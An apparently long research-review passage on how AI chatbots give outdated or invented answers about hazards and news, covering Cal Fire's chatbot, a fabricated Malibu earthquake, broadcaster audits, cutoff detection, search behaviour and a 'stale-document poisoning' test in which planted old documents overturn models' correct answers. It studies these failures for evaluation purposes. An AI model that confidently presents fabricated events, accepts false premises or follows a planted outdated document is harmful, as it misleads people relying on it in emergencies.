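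The chatbot's answers depended on wording even when the information hardly changes. It gave the reporters a list when they asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but when they asked about a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit", it gave them a link to the preparation site, sometimes with a statement that it wasn't sure about the items. Two of those three terms appear on the site. Fresher data would not fix this, because the chatbot already had the list and failed to connect it with the question.

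Cal Fire tested the chatbot before launch with a team of about four people, who asked the questions they expected from the public. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that an agency should set its performance criteria before it picks a supplier, and that ideally an independent body would write them. After launch, Cal Fire began reviewing users' questions and correcting answers. In early May the chatbot had no answer to "What can you help me with?" Cal Fire had fixed this by mid-June, when the chatbot responded with a list of its topics, including current fires. The fix makes the chatbot easier to use but does not affect how old its fire data are. Cal Fire plans to keep the chatbot until at least 2027.

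### The Malibu earthquake that never happened

Chatbots can also get a past event wrong even when plenty of accurate reports exist. In *Earthquake News in the Age of AI*, Stanley, Wardle and McBride compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews about a magnitude 4.7 earthquake that shook Malibu, California, on 12 September 2024. They chose an earthquake that many people had felt and the news had covered, but that had caused no further disasters. They asked the tools three questions and sorted the 201 lines of text in the answers.

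The first question was a request for information about the earthquake, identified by its magnitude, place and date. The answers were accurate and relied mainly on news stories and automated reports built from US Geological Survey data.

The second asked what people could learn about preparation and response "because of the Malibu earthquake", without a date or magnitude. ChatGPT described a magnitude 6.8 earthquake on 15 March 2024 that had damaged the Malibu Pier and many homes. No such earthquake happened. It would have released about 1,400 times as much energy as the real one, since each whole step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32. ChatGPT also mentioned a concrete beach house that had survived the Palisades fire, which was irrelevant to a question about earthquakes.

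One of ChatGPT's sources was a news-style web article about the same imaginary earthquake, with a photo the researchers suspected was AI-generated. Retrieval had found a page on the topic, and the reply followed it. The researchers call the answer "a hallucination based on a hallucination". Claude, given the same question, said it did not have enough information to answer.

The third question asked for general advice on dealing with an earthquake. Stanley and colleagues rated the answers highly accurate and generally thorough, although some sources were forums such as Reddit and Quora. The answers did not account for the user's location or cover the further hazards that an earthquake can trigger. For example, a person on a beach needs to know that a strong earthquake can be the first sign of a tsunami.

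The results fit the division between fixed and event-driven information. General advice was reliable, but details of a particular event were reliable only when the question identified the event precisely. People in an emergency are unlikely to type a magnitude and a date. The comparison covers only one earthquake, and the researchers could not reproduce the chatbots' answers, so it does not support a ranking of the four tools.

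### Outdated answers in the broadcasters' audit

The best large-scale evidence comes from tests of chatbots on news questions. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, using 30 shared questions based on what audiences were searching for.

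Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Most of these problems involved sourcing, such as a citation that did not support the claim next to it. On accuracy, the measure most relevant to this report, 20% of answers had significant problems, with little difference between the four assistants.

The audit describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, so the 20% includes outdated answers along with invented facts, altered quotations and misread sources. The published figures are not detailed enough to work out the share of each.

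The examples show how an assistant with web access can still give an outdated answer. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told a broadcaster that Francis was the current pope, more than five weeks after his death. Copilot did so even though the same reply gave the date of his death. Copilot also reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. It told a Canadian broadcaster that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. This was an accurate summary of a 2023 news story, but NATO had 32 members by the time Copilot answered.

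In the NATO case, the answer matched its source, so comparing the two would not have revealed the mistake. The reader would have had to check the source's date and know that the number could have changed since.

The question most like a hazard question was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened in March, about two months earlier, and the death toll was no longer changing quickly. But articles reporting each day's count were still online, and most had been correct on the day. Floods and wildfires also leave outdated articles online, with old road closures and evacuation zones.

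The audit's organisers had to settle their questions well in advance, so they included few fast-developing stories, which they already knew assistants handled poorly. The results therefore probably make assistants look more reliable than they would be in an emergency. However, the broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their own coverage where possible, which ordinary users don't do. This could have made sourcing look worse than it is in normal use.

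On the BBC's questions, the share of assistants' answers with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% six months later. The assistants had also almost stopped refusing to answer, declining 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full audit, or about 0.5%. For a question about an active hazard, a short refusal with a link to the official page would often be safer than a confident summary.

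Repeating the audit would take a lot of work, since a journalist could need hours to check a single answer. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still cited the October 2025 figures. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since run a longer test with fewer questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and scored the answers partly on whether they were current. Many answers were reliable, but the models sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to reflect a change in a policy or figure. Answers could also differ from one day to the next, which a test on a single day would not show.

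### Where search fails

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test of search, from February 2026. Over 14 days, the team turned BBC news stories into 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. They put each day's questions to six models with web search switched on, usually within 24 hours of publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 got 95.0% and GPT-5 got 85.0%. These scores are high, given that none of the models could have learned about the events in training.

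Search accounts for much of that success. Without it, accuracy on the questions about the United States and Canada fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so the models could often infer a likely answer from background information about the people and places involved. That ability is a risk when the question is about a hazard. If a model's training data shows that a canyon road usually reopens in May, the model can produce a plausible answer in May without searching for the road's current status.

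The researchers also sorted the 1,497 errors by cause:

- In 39% of errors, the search did not return enough relevant material.
- In 33%, it returned a source on the right topic with different details, and the model followed that source.
- In 8%, the model set aside what it had found in favour of its own reasoning.
- In 2%, it confused dates or gave outdated information.

Suzgun and colleagues think the last figure is too low, because mix-ups over dates are often counted in the second group. For example, an article about last year's flood in the same valley would count as a source on the right topic with different details.

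Outright search failures clustered around very local facts, such as incidents in a single village. Questions about trails, fords and minor roads are similarly local. The BBC is also one of the best-known news organisations, and the facts in its stories often appear on many other sites, whereas a ranger station's conditions page may be the only source for its information. Hazard questions have one advantage over news questions because many official alerts come in a structured format with an area and an expiry time, but the study did not test whether assistants use these alerts.

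Multiple-choice tests also make the models look more accurate than they would be in public use, because people who ask whether a beach is safe do not supply five possible answers. When the researchers asked one day's questions with and without answer options, average accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 71% without them.

A further experiment changed one fact in each question to give it a false premise. In one example, the BBC had reported who the nine victims of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe were, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One answer option repeated the article's description of the victims word for word. The correct response was that there was not enough information to answer.

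| Model | Right on ordinary questions | Right on questions with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

The size of each drop is approximate because the first column covers all six languages, while the other two cover only English questions about the United States and Canada. The researchers designed the questions to mislead, and they describe the results as suggestive rather than as a measure of everyday use. Still, worried people do ask questions like these, and someone who has seen a false post might ask, "Why did they cancel the tsunami warning?" The useful answer is that the warning is still active, but a model that accepts the premise will try to explain the cancellation.

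Detecting a false premise and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok 4 found the right answer most often but detected fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude. Detection may matter more for safety, because a user who learns that a warning might still be active has a reason to check.

### From single failures to failure rates

One saved answer is enough to prove that a failure can happen. For example, Grok announced a cancellation that had not taken place, and Cal Fire's chatbot called a six-day-old figure the latest. Such cases can also suggest a fix, such as refreshing the fire data more often.

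These tests cannot establish how often chatbots answer hazard questions wrongly. The tsunami errors came to light because users posted them, and people rarely post screenshots of correct answers. CalMatters asked only a few questions about a few fires. The two large studies used proper samples, but of news questions on topics such as popes, tariffs and NATO, so the finding that 20% of answers had serious accuracy problems may not hold for hazards such as avalanches.

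Small tests can also miss rare failures entirely. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to a share p of hazard questions, and the answers are independent, the chance that a test of n questions finds at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a chatbot fails on 1% of questions, a test of 30 questions has only a 26% chance of finding a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 questions. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

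Overall accuracy can mislead even in a large sample. If a place is under an official alert on 5% of days, an assistant that always answers "no alert" will be right 95% of the time, about the same as the best scores in the news study, but it will miss every alert. A useful test therefore has to report results for alert days separately.

Test results can depend on which model is tested and how testers reach it. In another trial, Full Fact asked models about claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors in five months. In one, three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook video of a September 2025 march for video of one in May 2026. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and said the ordinary Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tried them. OpenAI also said this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. These are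 fair reasons not to apply the figures to the consumer apps, but other companies build products on the developer channel. Google also ran its tests later, when the models could find more published corrections.

To get a better estimate for hazards, a tester could draw places at random from a live feed of active alerts, add similar places that have none, and ask each assistant about them in several ordinary wordings. Saving the alert and the reply at the same minute would show whether the answer was right when the user got it. Testers could also replay old alerts to a model instead of waiting for bad weather, as one group of researchers has done.

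<!-- For the editor: the researcher left it to you to decide whether The Star's copy of the SFGATE report may be used, so this section does not draw on it. Google's reply about AI Overviews is therefore missing. The 3:23, 3:27 and 10:30 p.m. entries and the AI Overviews complaints rest on your brief alone and need a source. Changes to the Cal Fire chatbot after mid-June 2025 were not researched. -->

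## Whether models notice that their knowledge is old

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. The model must first notice that what it learned in training may be out of date, and then decide to look up the answer. Researchers have tested both steps, but none of their test sets is about hazards. The questions cover news events, office-holders, medical guidelines and everyday chatbot questions, so the percentages don't measure how often models fail on tides or fire closures. The causes of failure apply to hazards better than the percentages do, especially where the facts in a test change in the same way as some kind of hazard information.

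### What year it is and where the knowledge ends

To work out how old its information is, a model needs today's date and the date its knowledge ends. An application can supply today's date in its hidden instructions, but that may not be enough. According to *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), models have two separate notions of the year. Later training can update the year a model gives when asked, but the year it associates with ordinary language resists such updates. A model could therefore state the right date and still answer as if the year were earlier.

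The end of a model's knowledge is harder to pin down because it can differ from the cutoff its developer states. LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, estimates it from the model's answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and kept 1,713 questions, roughly seven for each week. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The researchers instruct the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the correct one.

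With the scores in date order, a drop should appear where the training data run out. An algorithm called PELT looks for such drops by cutting the sequence into segments. In its usual form, it picks the cuts that make this total as small as possible:

sum of (score − average score of its segment)² + β × (number of cuts)

Every extra cut improves the fit a little, so the penalty β stops the algorithm from treating each bad week as a cutoff.

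| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Detected drops | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
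| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 4 shows one way a stated cutoff can mislead. Its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 after December 2024, close to the cutoff Anthropic gives. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that the developer later added a limited amount of newer text. If so, a change to an entry rule in autumn 2023 would fall well before the stated cutoff but in a period that the training data covers thinly.

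The method can also place a cutoff too early. Developers train some models to decline questions about events after a declared date, and these refusals score the same as ignorance, so the researchers track them separately. Guesses can make the cutoff appear too late, since a model has an even chance of guessing the winner of a tennis match.

Asking the assistant for its cutoff date is even less reliable. Every model in the table except GPT-4o gave a date earlier than its last detected drop. This error would be harmless if the models were cautious about anything after the date they gave, but GPT-OSS-120B, which gave September 2021, declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023. Its average score on that period was 0.19 out of 2. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, declined even fewer. The test explicitly invited "I don't know", which people planning a walk rarely do. The models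 date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may behave differently.

### Old and new versions of the same rule

News questions test whether a model has heard of an event. For rules and permits, the harder problem is that the model may have learned both the old version and the new one. Medical guidelines pose much the same problem, because people write about a guideline for years before the organisation that issued it replaces it.

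*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a multiple-choice test built from 721 differences between successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that match neither version, and "I don't know".

| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither version | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
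|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% | under 0.1% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the outdated one 84% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong recommendations. It also chose the outdated recommendation six times as often as "I don't know", so the option to admit ignorance did not prevent most of its outdated answers.

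GPT-4o used that option far more. Compared with GPT-4.1, it gave the outdated recommendation about 9 percentage points less often but the current one 26 points less often, so it lost nearly three correct answers for each outdated one it avoided. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways. This trade-off would be poor in an exam but could be good when someone asks about an evacuation route.

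Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined steadily as the guidelines got newer, even among those from well before the cutoff, whereas the news scores dropped sharply at the cutoff. They think newer guidelines appear in less of the training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. The same would apply to a campsite permit introduced shortly before a model's cutoff, since only a few pages would mention the permit and ten years of trip reports would describe camping there without one.

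Another of their experiments tested whether models connect a rule with the period when it applied. The researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether a statement matched the most recent guideline at the time. Correct answers would switch from the old version to the new in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did so in 3.6% of cases. In 78%, they changed back and forth with no coherent pattern.

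Including the date in the prompt may be an easy way to solve part of this problem. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives an outdated fact by default even though it has learned the newer one. Such conflicts made up about 4 to 10% of cases in the four open models tested, and putting a date at the start of the prompt brought out the newer fact in 61 to 81% of them. An assistant that always receives today's date should therefore make somewhat fewer mistakes about rules that changed before its cutoff, but the date can't bring out newer versions of rules that changed afterwards, because the model never learned them.

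### Looking for signs of staleness inside a model

If a model sounded less sure of its outdated answers, an application could run a search whenever confidence was low. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Geometry of Forgetting* on six open models with knowledge cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They wrote 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. They then used each person's or owner's start and end dates from Wikidata, a public database, to sort the answers into five main classes. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff is September 2022.

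| Class | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | What the model answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right name | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | An earlier holder | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020, when it was Sharp |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 |
| Stale-recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 |
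| Confabulation | Yes | Someone who never held the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 |

In every model, confabulations outnumbered the obsolete-current and stale-recall answers combined, by 864 to 355 in Llama 2. People who worry about knowledge cutoffs usually have obsolete-current answers in mind, but as in the rescue cases, many answers that look outdated were never right. These models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may invent fewer names.

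The confidence screen used entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one next word and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale-recall answers and 2.93 for confabulations, but the groups overlapped too much for the screen to work. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, 55% of stale-recall answers passed the screen on average, and 31% of stale-recall answers were more confident than the typical correct answer. Asking the same question several times would not help much either, because a model that has learned an old fact well repeats it consistently.

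Elbadry and colleagues then tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model as it begins its answer. The probe converts a weighted sum of those numbers into a probability that the fact has changed since training. The researchers set the weights using facts whose history they knew and tested the probe on different facts. It scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

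A probe could score well using only the year in the question, since facts are more likely to have changed in later years. To prevent this, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. They also gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cutoffs. In at least 97.5% of comparisons, the probe's output was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff.

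This is strong evidence that the probe detects something specific to each model. It cannot be detecting the change itself, because a model trained until 2022 contains no record of an appointment in 2024. The researchers explain the signal as competition between possible holders of the post. The model may also have learned how long coaches and prime ministers usually last. A model trained last June has no comparable trace of a rockslide that closed a road this morning. For hazards, a probe like this could at most flag that road closures are the sort of information that changes, which would still be enough to justify a search.

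The models made little use of the signal. When the researchers removed it from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed. A developer would have to build the probe into the product to use the signal, since people outside the company cannot read a commercial model's internal numbers.

### Deciding to search

Commercial assistants normally let the model decide whether to search. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) measures how well that works, and its latest version reports tests from August 2026. The main test has 288 questions whose answers changed after the models' cutoffs, such as who now runs a certain company. Kale gave four models a search tool and allowed up to two searches per question, but did not tell them to search.

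| Model | Searched | Correct with built-in search | Correct with external search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

None of the answers given without a search was correct, so a model's overall accuracy is the share of questions it searched for multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. GPT-5 searched for 92.1% of the questions and answered 71.4% of all questions correctly, so its accuracy when it searched was about 78%. Across the four models, skipped searches account for 18% to 40% of the wrong answers. If each model had searched every time and been as accurate as it was when it did search, accuracy would have risen only to between 67% and 78%.

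Most of the loss therefore came after the decision to search. Two annotators examined a sample of those failures and attributed roughly 40 to 50% to badly worded searches and a similar share to poor, insufficient or outdated sources, which the next section covers. Less often, a model found the right information but failed to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 76% of the time after one search and 27% of the time after two, probably because it searched again mainly when the first attempt had failed.

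The external set-up did better with a simple fixed routine. A program sent every question to Google and took the titles and short extracts of the top two results. The same model summarised them and answered from the summary. The model could not skip the search because the program always ran it. The gap of 19 to 25 percentage points does not measure the value of compulsory searching alone, because the search engine and the rest of the procedure also differed.

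Kale's questions were also easier to look up than many questions about hazards. They referred to the present with phrases such as "currently", and their answers were well-documented changes that one or two ordinary searches should find. A person on a beach is more likely to ask, "Can we walk round the headland?" That question has no such phrase, and its answer may be as local as the facts that search often missed in the news study.

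### Confidence when search is available

Stated confidence could help an assistant decide when to search, if it matches how often the model is right. Kale tested this by asking the models 783 questions about older facts that they could have learned in training, and requesting a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each answer. To calculate expected calibration error, the usual measure of the mismatch, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. For example, if a model is right on 70% of the answers it scores at 0.9, that group has a gap of 0.2.

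Without search, the error was between 0.08 and 0.14. With a search tool, it rose to between 0.17 and 0.27, even though the models got more answers right. Kale concludes that access to search made the models overconfident, including when retrieval had not settled the question.

The size of that effect is uncertain because the published figures are hard to reconcile. With search, GPT-5 got 90.7% of answers right. Even if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer, its confidence would have exceeded its accuracy by only 0.093, yet its reported calibration error is 0.17. Either some answers were underconfident or the two figures cover different sets of answers. Still, if having a search tool does raise confidence, a statement like "I'm confident the road is open" is weak evidence that the assistant found a current report about the road.

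### How often different assistants search

The models in Kale's test all searched for about nine in ten questions, but every question in the test needed a search. Models differ much more on ordinary prompts. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts. They chose 1,000 opening messages from the ChatGPT conversations and sent the same 1,000 to a model from each company. Half of the messages had originally triggered a search.

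GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash for 584, Grok-4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. So if two people ask different assistants the same question, one may get an answer from this week's web and the other an answer from training data that ended months ago.

Some of the variation comes from companies' instructions to their models about when to search. The researchers took these instructions from published copies of the system prompts (hidden instructions for how a model should behave) for three OpenAI models and swapped them. With its own search instructions, o4-mini searched for 634 prompts; with GPT-5.3-chat's, it searched for 478. Giving GPT-5.3-chat the o4-mini instructions, which call for a search at the slightest doubt about whether knowledge is current, raised its count only from 140 to 169. The model itself mattered more than the wording. A company that wants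 an assistant to check every question about an active hazard should therefore measure whether it does, because adding a sentence to the instructions may change very little. The swap covered only OpenAI's models and does not explain why Claude searched so much more.

Searching did not always improve answers. For the prompts each model had chosen to look up, an AI judge rated the factual accuracy of its answers with and without search on a scale of 1 to 5. Search raised the average for GPT-5.3-chat from 2.81 to 3.50, with similar gains for Grok and DeepSeek. The average for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched most, fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Guan and colleagues also had mixed results. One set of medical search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines by 5.6 percentage points, while another lowered it by 3.2.

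Claude's average score fell by only 0.12, which deserves little weight because the ratings are so noisy. When three people rated 30 answers for factual accuracy, their scores were usually within a point of each other, but a stricter measure of agreement was almost zero, about what chance would produce. The judge was within a point of the middle human score only 67% of the time. The larger gains for the other three models are harder to dismiss.

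Amani and colleagues also found that answers were better when a model chose not to search, and they conclude that models are good at judging when a search is unnecessary. That may be true, but the prompts answered without a search could also have been easier. The researchers did not rerun those prompts with a compulsory search, which would have shown whether some of the answers were out of date.

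An answer can contain old information even when the model searches first. The researchers split answers into separate claims and compared each with the pages the model had retrieved. At least 15 to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages and probably came from training. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims were rated 2.84 for accuracy on average, compared with 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation beside them. For example, an assistant might look up today's weather for a mountain pass, then add from memory that the hut at the top sells food.

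### Travel, weather and health questions

The donated conversations come closest to evidence about hazards, because the researchers sorted them by topic. Travel, weather, shopping and events had some of the highest search rates, while programming, mathematics and language had some of the lowest. On ChatGPT, travel questions triggered a search more often than health questions did. Search has become more common on all four platforms.

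This is mildly encouraging for people who ask about road closures or storms. However, travel is a broad category, and a model can reach a high search rate in it by looking up hotels and flights. The figures do not measure how often it searched when someone asked whether a route was safe.

Some hazard questions also don't look like travel or weather questions. Someone on holiday may ask whether it is safe to eat the mussels growing on the rocks. A model could treat this as a question about health or cooking and answer from memory with sound advice about cleaning them and discarding any that stay shut. But their safety this week can depend on whether there is a toxic algal bloom, which cooking does not make harmless, and whether the local authority has closed the beach to shellfish gathering.

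## What models do with outdated pages

Web pages stay online after the conditions they describe have changed, so a search today may return last week's river level or last year's closure. To answer correctly, an assistant has to judge whether each page still applies, but models are much better at following a page than at judging it.

### How old a fetched page can be

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that the cited pages with dates had a median age of 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT. The study compares companies' own pages with other sites, so cited pages about trails and beaches may be older or newer on average.

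Search tools also keep stored copies of pages, which adds a further delay. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues put pages on their own servers in autumn 2026, asked AI search services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could give the old version for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the changed page, about 60% of its answers were still out of date.

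The researchers also asked the models for numbers from public pages that change every few seconds or minutes, including an earthquake feed from the US Geological Survey. OpenAI's answers were typically about one hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven. Google's answers were almost always current, although its model copied the earthquake figure wrongly. The Hawaii tsunami warning in July 2025 lasted about eight hours, so at any point during it, an eleven-hour-old copy of an alerts page would have dated from before the earthquake that prompted the warning.

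Some official information may not reach the model at all. Messages in the Common Alerting Protocol are XML files, and OpenAI's tool refused 98% of the XML files that Chen and colleagues tried on public sites. The services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did not read text that a page loads with JavaScript, as many live maps do. After a page returned an error once, Anthropic's service kept reporting the error until the test ended, up to about 11 hours after the researchers had repaired the page. Official sites are most likely to fail under heavy traffic, which is when people need them. Most of these tests used the companies' developer channels, but the ChatGPT and Claude apps also answered one person's question from a copy of a page fetched for someone else.

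### One old document against a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested how an outdated document affects a model that already has the right answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which official guidance once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 came from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from online platform policies. For example, vitamin D with calcium was once a standard recommendation for preventing fractures, but medical authorities have since withdrawn or narrowed it.

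The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question with no document, and keep only the questions it gets right.
2. Ask again with a short document that gives a year and the old recommendation.
3. Count the answer as overturned if it no longer matches current guidance.

The first step keeps mistakes that the model would have made anyway out of the result. A second model labeled the answers current, outdated or unclear, and its labels matched the final human labels on 185 of 200 answers. Unclear answers count as overturned.

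On the medical questions, with no instruction about how to use the document, Llama 3.1 8B lost 16 of 53 correct answers (30%) and Qwen2.5 7B lost 19 of 51 (37%). When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned, the losses rose to 35 (66%) and 38 (75%), and neither model regained any of the answers it had lost. A company that wants its chatbot to stick to its own pages might well write such an instruction. It would be safe only while those pages were current, and Cal Fire's chatbot was using a fire figure that was six days old.

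When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the old medical document with a current one, the same models corrected 97% to 100% of their earlier mistakes, and no correct answer became wrong. The models followed old and new documents alike, which helps only if the search has found the right one.

Larger models were not reliably safer. When told to follow the document, Llama 3.1 70B lost 58 of 64 correct medical answers, a higher share than the smaller Llama model. GPT-5.5 got at least 92% of questions right without a document, but lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine. It did better in other subjects, losing 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The four open models also lost the smallest share of answers in software, between 17% and 35%. These rates vary too much to apply any one of them to beaches or mountain roads.

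With no instruction to follow the document, a heading that called it "most current" also raised Qwen's losses from 37% to 61%, though Llama's rose only from 30% to 34%. A web page headed "Latest conditions" keeps that heading after the conditions have changed. Real pages also contain clues to their age, such as photographs of snow or a comment from last Tuesday. The experiment's one-sentence documents had no such clues, so it did not test whether models use them.

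### The same document on two dates

Guidance from 2015 may have been correct until 2022. To test whether models can tell when an old document still applies, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources gave a clear end date for the old guidance. They showed each model the same old document and the same two possible answers, and changed only the stated date of the question, which was either before or after the guidance lapsed.

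A model that tracks validity should choose the old answer on the first date and the current answer on the second. The score is

share choosing the old answer while it is valid − share choosing it after it has lapsed

so a perfect model scores 1 and a model that ignores the date scores 0. In one version of the test, the models got only the dates of the document and the question. In the other two, they also learned when the guidance stopped applying, either from a sentence or from a small table.

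| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the correct switch in 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when the pages had only dates, and in 47 to 50 when the pages had a stated end of validity. The small models improved much less.

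The low scores in the first column are partly excusable. A person who read a 2015 guideline and knew the year was 2024 could not tell that the guideline had lapsed either, unless they had heard about the change. The earlier experiment is stronger evidence of poor judgement, because the models in it had already given the current answer and then abandoned it.

Asking a model to label the document first may not help. In a separate test, Llama 3.1 8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When told to follow the outdated documents, it still gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly before. The labels and the answers came from separate prompts, so the model could not see its own warning when it answered. An assistant that wrote the warning before answering might do better.

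The researchers also copied the two large models' internal numbers for the question date from one prompt into the other, and the preferred answer changed accordingly. Copying the numbers for the document's own date had almost no effect. The parts of the model involved also helped with ordinary comparisons, such as whether a number exceeds a threshold. This suggests that the large models can do the comparison once they have an end date.

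### What this suggests for alerts and bulletins

Official alerts usually carry an expiry time, the kind of information that helped the large models. An assistant would probably handle an alert better if the application gave the model the current time and stated plainly when the alert expires. This is an inference from an experiment that covered medicine, law, software and platform policy, but no hazards. The application could also compare the two times itself and give the model a sentence such as "This warning expired 40 minutes ago", so that a small model would not have to make a comparison it often gets wrong.

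Expired alerts are harder in one respect than the outdated guidelines, where the current answer was one of the two options. The river may still be high after a flood warning expires, and the old warning doesn't include an updated answer. The assistant needs to look for a newer message and, if it finds none, tell the user that the current status is unknown.

Many trail reports have no end date. An application could give the model the report's age and how often the ranger station normally updates it, but nobody has tested whether models use that information well.

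### Questions about the present

In those experiments, the researchers chose the document, but in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models had to find their own. The study uses 320 questions in Chinese, including 40 on weather and the environment, 34 on public safety and 18 on transport. A typical question is what Beijing's average temperature was over the past three days. To keep the answer key current, a small program for each question visits an authoritative website and extracts the correct answer while the model is working on it.

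Eight models took the test over six days in January 2026, using a search engine and a tool for opening pages. The best, Doubao-Seed-1.8 from the Chinese company ByteDance, averaged 46.5%. Claude 4.5 got 43.0% and GPT-5.2 got 41.0%. These scores are far below the 95% that the best models reached a month later on the multiple-choice BBC news questions, though newer models would probably do better on this test.

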